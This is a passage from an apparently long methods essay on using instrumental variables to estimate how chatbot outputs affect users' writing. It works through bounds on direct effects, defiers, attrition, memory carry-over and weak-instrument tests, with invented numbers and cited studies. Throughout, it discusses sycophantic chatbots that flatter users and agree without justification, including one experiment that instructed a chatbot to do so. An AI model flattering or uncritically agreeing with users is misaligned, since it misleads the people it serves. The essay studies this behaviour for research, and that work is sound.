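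A cleaner design would start from a single answer. Whenever a chatbot produces a hostile reply, a program could write two new versions, one that keeps the insult and one that replaces it with a harmless remark of the same length, and show one at random. Because the program would rewrite both, they would take equally long to produce and share any quirks the rewriting introduced. Users would see only insults that the chatbot had already written. This design assumes that the program can remove hostility without changing anything else. Raters who don't know the study's purpose could test this by comparing the pairs for accuracy, clarity and warmth, but the versions will probably differ in warmth because it is hard to make an insult as warm as a harmless remark.

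A researcher can also define the exposure as the whole bundle of features. The estimate is then the intention-to-treat effect of getting chatbot A instead of B, which is 1.4 points with the curt style and doesn't depend on the exclusion restriction. But this figure applies only to these two chatbots, and the company can't use it to decide what to fix. Reducing A's hostile replies to B's level while keeping its curt style would lower hostile writing by only 1.0 point.

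### Putting bounds on the direct effect

Often a researcher has only one instrument and suspects that it has some direct effect on the outcome. Conley, Hansen and Rossi (2012), in *Plausibly Exogenous*, developed methods for this situation and applied them to questions such as how much American retirement accounts add to people's savings. Their model adds the instrument itself to the equation for the outcome:

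Y = α + βD + γZ + ε

The usual analysis assumes that γ, the direct effect, is exactly zero. In their simplest method, the researcher instead states a range of plausible values. For each one, the researcher subtracts γZ from the outcome and estimates β in the usual way. With a coin flip, this means

β = (difference in language − γ) / difference in exposure

The table applies this formula to the curt chatbot. The observed difference in language is 1.4 points when the first stage is 20 points, and 0.5 points when the first stage is 2 points.

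| Assumed direct effect of curtness | Estimate, first stage of 20 points | Estimate, first stage of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 25 |
| 0.2 points | 6 | 15 |
| 0.4 points (the truth) | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 points | 4 | −5 |

If the researcher is confident that the direct effect lies between 0 and 0.6 points, the estimated effect of a hostile reply is between 4 and 7 points with the larger first stage. Sampling error widens this range. With 10,000 users on each chatbot, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.6 points either side of each estimate, so the combined interval runs from 1.4 to 9.6 points and still excludes zero. With the smaller first stage, it runs from roughly −30 to 50 points, which is too wide to be useful.

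The calculation can also show how large the direct effect of curtness would have to be to overturn the result. With the larger first stage, the confidence interval excludes zero as long as that effect is below about 0.9 points. A reader who finds a larger effect implausible can accept that hostile replies have some effect, without agreeing on its exact size.

The bounds depend on the assumed range, and a researcher who wants a clear result may be tempted to choose a narrow range. Conley and colleagues also let the researcher specify a probability distribution for the direct effect. This usually narrows the interval, but the researcher has to justify the distribution too.

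van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018), in *Beyond plausibly exogenous*, suggest getting the value from data. They estimate the direct effect in a group whose exposure the instrument does not change, then use it in Conley and colleagues' method. For the two chatbots, this group might be people who had previously used a chatbot only to translate short texts, if neither A nor B is ever hostile in such conversations. Any difference in hostile writing between A's and B's users in this group must then come from something other than hostile replies.

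The researcher has to define the group by what people did before the coin flip. Selecting everyone who received no hostile reply would leave different kinds of people on A and B, because some users who get hostile replies from A would get polite ones from B. The method also assumes that curtness affects people who use the chatbot for translation as much as it affects other users, but someone who wants a sentence in Spanish may not mind a curt answer.

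Estimates from small groups are also imprecise. Suppose 2,000 translators on each chatbot write hostile messages at rates of 1.4% and 1.0%. The estimated direct effect of 0.4 percentage points happens to be correct, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.1 points. Using that range in the formula gives effects of hostile replies between 1.6 and 8.4 points, without accounting for chance variation in the main comparison.

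### Which features belong to sycophancy

A curt style is clearly not part of the definition of an insult. Sycophancy is harder to define because agreement, praise and warmth could each be part of the exposure or a separate cause of how users write. The definition used so far includes unjustified agreement and unearned praise but not a warm tone, so any effect of a warm tone on users' language violates the exclusion restriction.

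Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, use a different definition, which includes uncritical reinforcement of the user's emotions, such as telling a furious user that anyone would feel the same. They distinguish this from empathy, which involves understanding the other person. Many classifiers would struggle to make that distinction. A study using this definition would also count as exposure some emotional language that another study would treat as a flaw in the instrument.

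*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) separates agreement (whether the chatbot adopts the user's position) from praise (how highly it rates the user or their work). It found that most excessive praise was for the work, so a chatbot can flatter someone's essay without changing its position on anything. There is also evidence that agreement and praise have different causes inside a model. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found separate directions in models' internal activity for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement, and could strengthen or weaken each without affecting the others.

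Users may not clearly distinguish uncritical agreement from sycophancy as a whole. On the questionnaire in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), ratings of a chatbot's uncritical agreement had correlations of 0.86 and 0.83 with its overall sycophancy score, though some correlation is expected because agreement is one facet of the scale. Warmth tracks sycophancy less consistently. Participants in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) rated critical replies as the least warm, but warmth did not keep rising as replies became more sycophantic, except at the most extreme level in conflicts within personal relationships. A correction for warmth that works for questions about relationships may therefore be wrong for other topics.

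An estimate can depend on which feature of the chatbot's output the researcher labels, even when the data stay the same. Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises the share of users who receive unjustified agreement by 20 points and the share who receive unearned praise by 40 points. If agreement raises a person's chance of writing self-justifying messages by 2 points and praise raises it by 1.5 points, the new version raises the average chance by 0.20 × 2 + 0.40 × 1.5 = 1 point. A researcher who measures only agreement will attribute the whole increase to it and estimate its effect as 1/0.20 = 5 points. One who measures only praise will make the same mistake and get 1/0.40 = 2.5 points.

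This is a realistic worry. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 people make choices in economic and social tasks, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The instruction made the chatbot more agreeable and more flattering in all 30 tasks, and much more inclined to favour arguments on the user's side. Participants also found the conversations less useful and less enjoyable. The randomly assigned instruction is therefore an instrument for all of these changes at once.

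The study also shows how a bundle can reverse a conclusion. Even the ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic, yet the choices of people with opposite leanings were 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to it than if they had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to the useful information the chatbot also gave. A researcher who used access to the ordinary chatbot as an instrument for sycophancy would conclude that sycophancy moves people away from their initial views. Comparing the two chatbots gives the opposite answer, because the more sycophantic one brought people's choices together less. These results concern choices, but the same mistake is possible with language. Someone who talks to a flattering chatbot may hedge more in their writing simply because it mentioned a fact they had overlooked.

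Randomly assigning each feature separately would help, but the effect of one may depend on another. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) reports an experiment with 224 people that varied whether a chatbot was complimentary or neutral and whether it adapted its stance to the user's. Adapting reduced trust when the chatbot was complimentary and increased it when the chatbot was neutral. If users' language responds in the same way, neither agreement nor praise has a single effect for an instrument to estimate. A study would need all four combinations: a plain chatbot, one that only agrees, one that only praises and one that does both.

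## What users do after the draw: steering, retrying and leaving

Even when people are randomly assigned to chatbots that differ only in how much they flatter, they still influence what they read afterwards. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts or instructions for reducing sycophancy. Some users had learned to ask questions that gave no hint of the answer they wanted. Others had moved to a competing chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. The 8% figure is only a rough guide to how common such instructions are, because it comes from word lists and covers only people who chose to post.

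Many of these choices don't invalidate an instrumental-variable estimate. People who told the chatbot to be blunt before the study began, or who would demand praise from either version, are not compliers. *Tolerating defiance?* (de Chaisemartin, 2017) explains that such people make an estimate less precise and less general, but not invalid.

Users' choices in response to the draw need more care. Suppose a user gets the flattering version and, after two days of praise, tells the chatbot to stop. If the study measures exposure only in the second week, it will record none, although the earlier praise may still affect how they write. If it does, the exclusion restriction fails. Measuring exposure from the moment of assignment avoids this problem. Users who leave for another chatbot are harder to deal with because the company's logs don't show what the other chatbot writes.

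Regenerating an answer also gives users back some choice over the reply they end up with. Suppose a model's replies are flattering half the time, at random, and half of users want flattery. Those users ask for a second reply if the first is blunt, while the rest keep whatever they get. Flattery affects nobody's language, but 12% of the people who want it write self-justifying messages regardless of the reply, compared with 8% of the others. The rate is then 10.4% among people who end up with a flattering reply and 9.3% among those who end up with a blunt one, entirely because the users who want flattery regenerate blunt replies.

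If the researcher instead groups people by their *first* reply, the rate is 10% in both groups, which is correct. The first reply can still serve as an instrument for seeing any flattery. Everyone whose first reply is flattering sees some, and a quarter of everyone else sees some on the second try, so the first stage is 75 percentage points. But the people who tried again also read a blunt reply, and the estimate is valid only if that reply had no effect of its own.

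### When the same draw raises and lowers exposure

Fresh and Shin warn that an uncivil chatbot may make some conversations more hostile while other users steer theirs towards friendliness or disengage. Steering the chatbot towards civility does not in itself violate monotonicity. If a user like the therapist in their example would meet no hostility from either chatbot, she is never exposed. She is a defier only if the uncivil chatbot leads to more civility than the civil one would have.

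This can happen when people take precautions. Suppose the uncivil chatbot is sharp from its first greeting, so a cautious user immediately tells it to be polite and never receives a hostile reply. With the civil chatbot, the same user gives no such instruction and is insulted two weeks later in an argument about politics. Leaving can have a similar effect if the study counts hostile replies. Someone who quits the uncivil chatbot after one insult might have stayed with the civil chatbot for months and received three.

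Defiers can reverse the sign of an estimate. In the following invented example, a hostile reply raises every complier's chance of writing hostile messages by 2 percentage points and every defier's by 12. Defiers might react more strongly because the people who take precautions against insults are the ones most upset by them.

| Group (users per chatbot) | Receive a hostile reply from | Write hostile messages, uncivil chatbot | Write hostile messages, civil chatbot |
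|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers (3,000) | Uncivil chatbot only | 120 | 60 |
| Defiers (1,000) | Civil chatbot only | 30 | 150 |
| Never exposed (6,000) | Neither | 60 | 60 |
| All (10,000) | | 210 | 270 |

The uncivil chatbot exposes 30% of its users and the civil one 10%, so the estimate is

(0.021 − 0.027) / (0.30 − 0.10) = −0.006 / 0.20 = −0.03

or minus 3 points. It suggests that hostile replies make people milder, although they have the opposite effect on everyone who receives one. The intention-to-treat effect of −0.6 points is correct, since the uncivil chatbot really does produce fewer hostile writers by putting cautious users on their guard. The mistake is to attribute that difference to hostile replies. *Counting Defiers* (2019) makes the related point that defiers make even the effect of assignment difficult to interpret.

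*Bridging Methodologies* (2024) shows that the estimate gives compliers a weight of 1 + λ and defiers a weight of −λ. This can be rearranged as

estimate = effect on compliers + λ × (effect on compliers − effect on defiers)

where λ is the share of defiers divided by the first stage. Here λ is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, and 2 + 0.5 × (2 − 12) gives −3 again. A small first stage makes λ larger, so defiers do more damage when the two chatbots expose similar numbers of people.

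Even a few defiers can matter if the estimated effect is small. *Phase transition of the monotonicity assumption in learning local average treatment effects* (2021) proves that the data may then fail to reveal whether the effect on compliers is positive or negative, even if the effect on defiers has the same sign. In the original coin-flip example, where the estimate is 5 points, defiers could produce the entire estimate while hostile replies had no effect on compliers. This could happen if only 1% of users were defiers, provided that all of them would write hostile messages unless they received a hostile reply. No one would expect so extreme a reaction, but the estimate can't rule it out, so a researcher has to do so by argument.

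de Chaisemartin shows that a weaker condition than monotonicity is enough. The estimate is still a valid average effect for some of the compliers if the others include a group that matches the defiers in size and average effect, because that group and the defiers cancel out. For a yes-or-no outcome, this holds whenever the effect on defiers has the same sign as the estimate. A researcher who is confident that hostile replies don't make defiers milder can therefore interpret a positive estimate as a real effect on some compliers. The same reasoning gives no support to a negative estimate like the one above. With three times as many compliers as defiers, the estimate would have been positive if the effect on defiers had been less than three times the effect on compliers, or 6 points instead of 12.

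Another solution is to find the defiers in advance. *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal, 2026) describes *weak monotonicity*, which allows both compliers and defiers as long as no group of similar people contains both. Suppose earlier chats show that 2,000 users have given a chatbot instructions about its tone, and that these users include all 1,000 defiers and no compliers. Among these users, the uncivil chatbot lowers exposure by 50 points and hostile writing by 6, which gives the correct effect of 12 points. Among the other 8,000 users, it raises exposure by 37.5 points and hostile writing by 0.75, which gives the correct effect of 2 points.

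Two-stage least squares can combine the groups by using assignment within each group as a separate instrument. It weights each group by the square of its first stage, so a negative first stage no longer produces a negative weight. The combined estimate is about 5.1 points, compared with a true average of 4.5 for compliers and defiers together.

With many small groups, this method has its own bias and needs a further correction. Słoczyński and colleagues illustrate both steps with data on bail judges. The usual estimate is that detention before trial lengthens incarceration by 666 days. Allowing for defiers reduces this to about 130 days, and also correcting for the number of instruments reduces it to between 51 and 56 days, which is not statistically different from zero.

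A study can also randomise a single reply and measure the user's next message, which leaves no time for steering, but some users will never send another message.

### Missing messages from people who leave

Suppose a program gives 10,000 randomly chosen users a hostile reply and another 10,000 a mild one, and everyone sees the reply they were assigned. The researcher wants to know whether the hostile reply makes users' next messages more hostile.

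| | Mild reply | Hostile reply |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Continue the conversation | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Continue and write a hostile message | 150 | 180 |
| Hostile messages as a share of those who continue | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Hostile messages as a share of all users | 1.5% | 1.8% |

Among users who continue, the difference is 1 percentage point, but this compares different kinds of people. The hostile reply drove some users away, while similar users in the mild group stayed in the data. If the people who leave after an insult tend to be gentle, those who remain will look more hostile even if the insult changed nobody's language.

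Economists face the same problem when they study wages, which exist only for people with jobs. Lee (2009), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed a solution for a randomised trial of Job Corps, an American training programme. The researcher removes the surplus people from the group with more observed outcomes. Nobody knows which people are surplus, so the researcher considers the two most extreme possibilities.

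In the chatbot example, the mild group has 500 more people who continue, or 10% of its 5,000. Perhaps none of the 500 wrote a hostile message. The remaining 4,500 would then include all 150 hostile writers, and the difference would be

180/4,500 − 150/4,500 = 4.00% − 3.33% = 0.67 points

At the other extreme, all 150 hostile writers were among the 500. The remaining 4,500 would include none, and the difference would be

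180/4,500 − 0/4,500 = 4.0 points

The effect on people who would continue after either reply is therefore between 0.67 and 4.0 points, before allowing for sampling error. The lower bound has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the data don't quite exclude zero at the 5% level.

These bounds require random assignment and the assumption that a hostile reply never makes anyone continue who would have left after a mild one. (If hostile replies could only make people stay, the researcher would trim the other group.) Lee calls this assumption fundamentally untestable. It is doubtful here because an insult may provoke a retort from someone who was about to close the app, much as refusals led some users in RAW to push harder.

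A few such people would be enough to undermine the result. If 30 of the 10,000 users who got the hostile reply stayed only to insult the chatbot back, removing them leaves 150 hostile writers in that group. The mild group might have at least as many, so the lower bound falls to zero.

Lee explains that without the assumption, the data are informative only if the two continuation rates add up to more than 1. Here they are 0.50 and 0.45, so it is possible that every user who continued after one reply would have left after the other. Even with rates of 0.60 and 0.54 and the same shares of hostile messages among those who continue, the bounds would run from about −13 to 15 points.

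The width of the trimming bounds depends on the gap between the two groups' continuation rates, not on how many people leave. In the Job Corps data, about 54% of wages were missing 90 weeks after random assignment, but similar proportions of both groups had jobs, and the bounds on the wage effect were 4.2% and 4.3%. At 208 weeks, 61% of the training group and 57% of the control group had jobs, and the bounds widened to roughly −2% and 9%. If flattery barely affects who continues, a study of it could likewise get narrow bounds even if most users leave.

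Information from before the experiment can narrow the bounds. Suppose 500 of the mild group's 5,000 continuing users had often sworn at chatbots before, and these 500 wrote 100 of the 150 hostile messages. If the hostile reply drives away 10% of frequent swearers and 10% of everyone else, the researcher removes 50 frequent swearers and 450 other users from the mild group. At least 50 of the remaining frequent swearers must then have written hostile messages, so the upper bound falls from 4.0 points to 2.9.

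Researchers should also compare an outcome that exists for everyone, such as whether a user continued *and* wrote a hostile message. This comparison requires no assumption about who leaves. In the table, the rates are 1.8% after a hostile reply and 1.5% after a mild one, a difference of 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.7. However, this outcome mixes the effect on hostility with the effect on continuing, because people who leave can't write anything hostile in the chat. If the hostile reply had driven away so many users that only 3,500 continued, and 4% of those had written hostile messages, the rate would have been 1.4%, lower than in the mild group. Researchers should therefore report the effect on continuing as well. It would be even better to measure messages that people send elsewhere, since someone who closes the app after an insult may take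 the anger out on somebody else.

### Later turns and saved memory

When the coin assigns a chatbot for a whole conversation, each hostile reply can change the user's next message, which changes the next reply. Suppose chatbot A raises the chance of a hostile reply by 20 points at turn 1 and by 10 points at turn 5, and replies at other turns have no effect. If A's users are 1 point more likely to write hostile messages afterwards, then

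0.20β₁ + 0.10β₅ = 1

where β₁ and β₅ are the effects, in percentage points, of a hostile reply at each turn. The equation holds if β₁ is 5 and β₅ is 0, but also if they are 2 and 6, or 0 and 10. One coin flip gives one equation, and no amount of data will determine two unknowns from it. A researcher who measures only exposure at turn 1 will get 5 points in all three cases.

A new random draw at turn 5 supplies the missing information. Fresh and Shin relate this design to medical trials that reassign patients during treatment. Randomising the reply at turn 5 lets researchers estimate the effect of that reply. If they also randomise the reply at turn 1, they can estimate the effect of the opening reply, including any changes it causes in the turns between.

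The second draw includes only users who reach turn 5, and the first draw affects who does. Among those users, comparing the ones who get a hostile reply at turn 5 with the ones who get a mild reply is still valid. Comparing them by the reply they got at turn 1 brings back the bias from users leaving, so the estimate of the first draw's effect should include everyone who took part in that draw.

The effect of a later reply may also depend on the conversation so far. Fresh and Shin give the example of an uncivil message, which does the most harm in a civil conversation and almost none in one that is already uncivil. Suppose an insult raises the chance of a hostile response by 10 percentage points in friendly conversations, 4 in tense ones and 0 in hostile ones. On a service where 70% of conversations are friendly, 20% tense and 10% hostile, the average effect is 7.8 points. On a service where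 the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, it is 3.2 points. The averages differ even if users of both services react to insults the same way in each type of conversation.

Researchers can also draw again for each new conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann did this in their study of choices. Each participant completed ten tasks in random order and went through all three conditions, including one without a chatbot. Comparing each person's results across conditions removes stable differences between people. The same design could measure language, but flattery in one task may affect what someone writes in the next.

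Randomizing the order of tasks largely removes the bias from carry-over between them. Suppose flattery raises self-justifying wording by 4 points in the current task and by 2 points in the following one. Tasks of every kind will sometimes follow a flattering one, so most of the carry-over cancels out. Each person has only three or four flattering tasks, so one is slightly less likely to follow another, and the estimate would be about 3.8 points instead of 4. Researchers could measure the carry-over itself by comparing tasks done without a chatbot according to which kind of task came just before.

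Memory saved by the chatbot is a more serious obstacle. After a session with a flattering version, it may have stored a note that the user is a gifted writer with an unfair boss. If the coin assigns the blunter version next time, the note may make that version flatter more often. Suppose the flattering version normally flatters in 60% of replies and the blunter one in 40%, but the note raises the blunter version's rate to 50%. The first stage in the second session is then 20 points for people who had the blunter version before and 10 points for the others. The note may also change the advice the user gets, so the first draw could affect the user's later language that way too.

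A company could prevent this by switching memory off or keeping a separate memory for each version, but either change would make the chatbot less like the one people normally use. Or it could leave memory on, assign each person one version for the whole study, and estimate the effect of using that version for months, without trying to separate the effects of individual sessions.

### Whose language the estimate describes

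In most of these designs, such as when a platform offers new users a character, the compliers are people who take what they are given. But concern about harmful output is often about people who seek it out. Noshin and colleagues found about as much positive as negative feeling about sycophancy in the Reddit discussions. Some of the people who valued affirmation were isolated, had experienced trauma or had mental health problems. They could be more vulnerable to flattery than the average complier, or could benefit from it.

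People who choose flattery may also differ in what they want from a conversation. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, participants who preferred the sycophantic chatbot after trying three chatbots were more likely than the others to report that it understood them best, but no more likely to report that it gave the most useful advice. Someone who wants to feel understood may adopt a chatbot's account of a quarrel more readily than someone who wants information.

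In the original coin-flip example, 2,000 of chatbot A's 10,000 users were compliers, and another 1,000 would have received a hostile reply from either chatbot. If the company removed all of A's hostile replies, the estimate of 5 points implies 100 fewer hostile writers among the compliers. The 1,000 always-exposed users include 210 hostile writers, and the instrument gives no information about how many of them would stop. If hostile replies never make anyone milder, the total reduction could be anything from 100 to 310.

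de Chaisemartin describes a disagreement among economists about whether such local effects are useful for policy. Some argue that a policy-maker deciding whether to treat everyone needs the average effect for the whole population. Others would report the local effect together with bounds on that average, because it at least indicates how large the effect can be.

A stronger intervention, in which the company randomly withheld hostile replies even from users who asked for them, could make those users compliers too. They are also the users most likely to rephrase the request, try another character or leave for a competitor, so the study would need to follow them outside the chat.

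## How to test and report an instrument

Researchers can't verify independence, exclusion or monotonicity directly, but they can look for patterns that a valid instrument would not produce. Such *falsification tests* can show that an instrument is invalid, but passing them doesn't prove that it is valid. In *Negative Control Falsification Tests for Instrumental Variable Designs*, Danieli, Nevo and colleagues (2023) surveyed the most-cited instrumental-variable articles in leading economics journals and found that 51% reported at least one falsification test.

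### Variables the instrument should not predict

The most common test replaces the outcome with something the instrument can't have affected. Danieli and colleagues describe a study that used the position of Fox News in local cable line-ups as an instrument for watching it. Cable companies might have given the channel a better position in conservative areas, so the researchers checked whether its position predicted the Republican vote share in 1996 and found no evidence that it did.

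A chatbot study can run the same test on several variables.

| Variable | What a relationship with the instrument could mean | When the test misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Language before assignment | More hostile people ended up with the more hostile chatbot | The user already knew that chatbot |
| First prompt | The groups wanted different things | The user had already seen a name or greeting |
| Time and topic of first use | The groups arrived at different times or for different reasons | The odds of assignment changed over time |

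Topics from later conversations are unsuitable because a hostile chatbot may stop people from discussing personal problems with it. Danieli and colleagues describe a similar mistake in research on air pollution. Several studies assumed that pollution could not affect hospital admissions for non-respiratory illnesses, but it can fill hospitals with respiratory patients, which affects other admissions.

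A valid instrument can also fail the test because the researcher adjusts for background variables too crudely. Suppose a company assigns 50% of new users to hostile chatbot A in one week, 80% in the next and 50% in the week after. Each week 10,000 people join, and 3%, 6% and 3% of them have written hostile messages before. Assignment is random within each week, yet overall 4.3% of A's users and 3.5% of B's have written such messages. Controlling for a straight-line trend over the three weeks does not remove this gap. Comparing users who joined in the same week does, and the main estimate needs the same adjustment.

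An instrument needs the test even if its design includes a lottery. Danieli and colleagues re-examined an instrument built from school lotteries and found that it was related to pupils' earlier characteristics, because part of its construction was not random.

An instrument may pass the test only because the data are too noisy to reveal a gap. With 10,000 users per chatbot, 3% of whom used hostile language earlier, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.7 percentage points. If a gap that size went undetected and persisted in later language, it would bias the estimate by more than 3 points with a first stage of 20 points, and by more than 30 points with a first stage of 2. Researchers should therefore report the gap in earlier language and its confidence interval, both divided by the first stage, as well as whether the gap is statistically significant.

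Checking twenty variables separately at the 5% level produces about one false alarm on average. To avoid this, a researcher can predict the instrument from all of them at once and test them jointly. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, used both approaches in the Indian experiment mentioned earlier, which replaced some users' personalised feeds with randomly chosen posts. Gender, location, the week people joined and their earlier use of the platform did not predict who got the random feed.

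Another kind of test keeps the outcome but replaces the instrument with a similar variable that can't have affected the exposure. If a platform offers each user a new character every week, next week's offer can't have changed this week's language. A relationship between the two would suggest that the platform chooses its offers to suit the user. Danieli and colleagues warn that the researcher must hold the real instrument constant in this test. Otherwise, next week's offer may predict this week's language merely because it resembles this week's offer. Only 24% of the articles using the test reported holding the real instrument constant. The test can also mislead if the platform uses this week's language to choose next week's offer.

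### Groups whose exposure did not change

An instrument should have no effect on language among people whose exposure to chatbot outputs it does not change. Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, recommend testing this when a researcher can identify such a group in advance. One such group would be the people who used a chatbot only for translation in the earlier example of bounds on direct effects.

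Kalra's results show how an instrument can fail. Among users who had previously seen the most toxic content, the random feed cut the number of toxic posts viewed by 49%. Among those who had seen the least, it added about 3 toxic posts a month to the usual 10. Exposure to toxic posts changed least for users in the middle, but they also viewed fewer posts of all kinds. The random feed must have affected them in some other way, probably by showing them posts that interested them less. It is therefore not a valid instrument for the effect of toxic posts on platform use, and there is good reason to doubt it as an instrument for their effect on users' language.

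The same figures show that monotonicity fails, because the random feed raised exposure for one group and lowered it for another. Tests on earlier language can't detect this failure. Chatbot researchers should likewise measure the first stage separately in groups defined before assignment, such as people who had and had not told a chatbot to be polite. If the estimates have opposite signs, some users are defiers, though there may still be defiers when the signs match.

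### Comparing estimates

Among Call of Duty players, the estimated effect was far larger for friends who had chosen each other than for strangers. A chatbot company could make a cleaner comparison by letting a random half of new users choose a character and assigning the other half a character at random. It would then estimate the effect of hostile replies in each half, using the characters' scores on fixed prompts as the instrument.

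The two halves start out alike, so a large gap would mean that choice biases the estimate, that people respond differently to characters they chose, or that the compliers differ. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but the estimate from assigned characters is safer. If each estimate has a standard error of 1.3 points, the standard error of their difference is about 1.8 points, so the company would miss a real gap of 3 points more often than not.

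A study with several instruments can also test whether they give the same answer. Economists call this an *overidentification test*. In the earlier comparison with chatbot B, A's curt style raised the estimate from the true 5 points to 7. Suppose another chatbot, E, is half as curt as A and gives hostile replies to 20% of its users, compared with 10% for B. Relative to B, E's extra hostile replies add 0.5 points to its users' hostile writing and its curtness adds 0.2, so the estimate is

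(0.5 + 0.2) / 0.10 = 7 points

The two instruments give the same estimate, which is wrong by 2 points. This can easily happen when the more hostile chatbots are also curter. Valid instruments can also give different estimates because each has its own compliers, and Lal and colleagues note that the test often has little power to detect a real problem.

Agreement between methods has the same limitation as agreement between instruments. Kireyev used four estimators to study refusals and found that they mostly agreed, but points out that their agreement can't support their shared assumption that refusals are random among similar prompts.

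Comparing the instrumental estimate with the ordinary regression estimate can also help reveal an invalid instrument. Lal and colleagues replicated 67 political science articles with 70 instrumental-variable designs. The instrumental estimate was larger than the ordinary one in 97% of the designs and at least five times as large in 34%, even though researchers usually adopt instruments because they fear that the ordinary estimate is too high. The ratio of the two estimates was largest where the instrument was weakest in studies without random assignment, but this pattern almost disappeared in experiments. Lal and colleagues conclude that many of the instruments were probably invalid and that small first stages magnified the error.

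### Weak instruments

An instrument is *weak* when the first stage is small compared with its standard error. With one instrument, the F statistic is the square of the ratio between the two. For decades, researchers treated an instrument with an F above 10 as strong enough. *Weak-instrument-robust subvector inference in instrumental variables regression* (2024) traces this rule to a proof that, with one instrument and an expected F above 10, the usual 95% confidence interval contains the true effect at least 85% of the time in large samples.

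*Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (2020) considers a researcher who reports the usual 95% confidence interval when the first-stage F is at least 10 and an unlimited interval when it is lower. It calculates that these intervals have a confidence level of 88.7%, and the level is lower still if researchers abandon studies with a low F. The usual interval is a valid 95% interval only when F is at least 104.7.

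*Instrument strength in IV estimation and inference* (Keane and Neal, 2023) shows that, even at higher values of F, the standard error tends to be too small in the samples where the estimate is closest to the biased ordinary regression estimate. If hostile users attract hostile replies, a study with a weak instrument is therefore most likely to look precise when it has failed to remove that confounding. *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* (Keane and Neal, 2024) reports that when F is between 10 and 20, the ordinary regression estimate has a high probability of being closer to the truth than the instrumental variables estimate. Angrist and Kolesár, however, argue that the usual methods are reliable when a study has one instrument and independent observations.

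Keane and Neal recommend the *Anderson–Rubin test*, even with strong instruments, because it stays accurate however weak the instrument is. The researcher picks a possible effect, subtracts it from the outcome of every exposed user, and checks whether outcomes still differ between the two chatbots' users. In the original coin-flip example, an effect of 12 points would imply a difference of 0.12 × 0.20 = 2.4 points between the chatbots. The actual difference is 1.0 point, and the remaining gap of 1.4 points is more than five times its standard error, so the researcher rejects 12 points. The researcher repeats this for every possible effect, and the confidence interval consists of the effects that the test does not reject.

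The table compares the two kinds of interval when the true effect is 5 points, each chatbot has 10,000 users, and the data match their expected values.

| First stage | F | Usual 95% interval | Anderson–Rubin interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1,330 | 2.5 to 7.5 | 2.5 to 7.5 |
| 2 points | 20 | −18 to 28 | −24 to 28 |
| 0.8 points | 3.4 | −53 to 63 | No limits |

The second row would pass the old rule, although the data are compatible with almost any effect. In the last row, the first stage is not significantly different from zero and the data can't rule out any effect size. Only the Anderson–Rubin interval shows this. To test for no effect, the researcher subtracts nothing, so the test is whether the intention-to-treat effect differs from zero.

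Among the 70 designs that Lal and colleagues replicated, the number with no statistically significant effect rose from 7 to 12 under the Anderson–Rubin test. An alternative, tF, keeps the usual estimate and standard error but requires stronger evidence when F is low. *An Empirical Comparison of Weak-IV-Robust Procedures in Just-Identified Models* (Li, 2025) compared the two methods on published economics results. The Anderson–Rubin interval was shorter in about 97% of the 127 cases where Li could compare the two intervals at the 5% level, though tF has a theoretical advantage in expected length.

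Neither method corrects for an invalid instrument. *Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test* (2026) extends the Anderson–Rubin test to allow a stated range of direct effects of the instrument on the outcome, which combines the earlier bounds with protection against weak instruments.

The usual check on F is inadequate when a study has many instruments, such as a separate indicator for each of several hundred characters, according to *Inference with Many Weak Instruments* (2020). With more than one instrument, the Anderson–Rubin interval can also be misleadingly narrow. *Weak instruments in multivariable Mendelian randomization* (2024), which concerns genetic variants as instruments, explains that this can happen when the instruments disagree, because few values are then compatible with all of them.

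### Counting independent units

Suppose a researcher has a million conversations, 125,000 with each of eight models, and uses each model's rate of hostile replies as the instrument. Each model also has other traits that affect all its users, such as its humour or speed. Even if users are assigned to models at random, the hostility rate varies only between models, so the analysis amounts to fitting a line through eight points.

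Suppose eight models' hostility rates have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, and the models' quirks shift users' hostile writing by amounts that are unrelated to hostility and have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If the estimate is 5 points and the researcher treats every conversation as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 4.5 to 5.5. If the researcher treats the models as the units, it runs from about 1 to 9. Adding more models would narrow the second interval, but adding ten million conversations with the same eight would barely change it.

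The researcher can still measure precisely how users' language differs between these eight models, but attributing the differences to hostility is uncertain. With only two chatbots, as in the coin-flip example, the researcher can't estimate from the data how much such quirks vary, so the narrow interval is correct only if the exclusion restriction holds exactly. An update that reaches everyone on the same day is also a single event, no matter how many people use the chatbot.

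Lal and colleagues say that standard errors should reflect the level of assignment, and that the usual correction for grouping still overstates precision when there are few groups. With eight models, a simple remedy is to analyse the eight model averages and use the wider confidence intervals suited to very small samples.

Conversations by the same person are not independent. In Kireyev's largest set of conversations, 92.9% came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. In the set with the puzzling positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, allowing for repeated users made the standard error 6.55 times as large. The 29,936 conversations therefore held about as much information as 700 independent ones.

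### How many users a study needs

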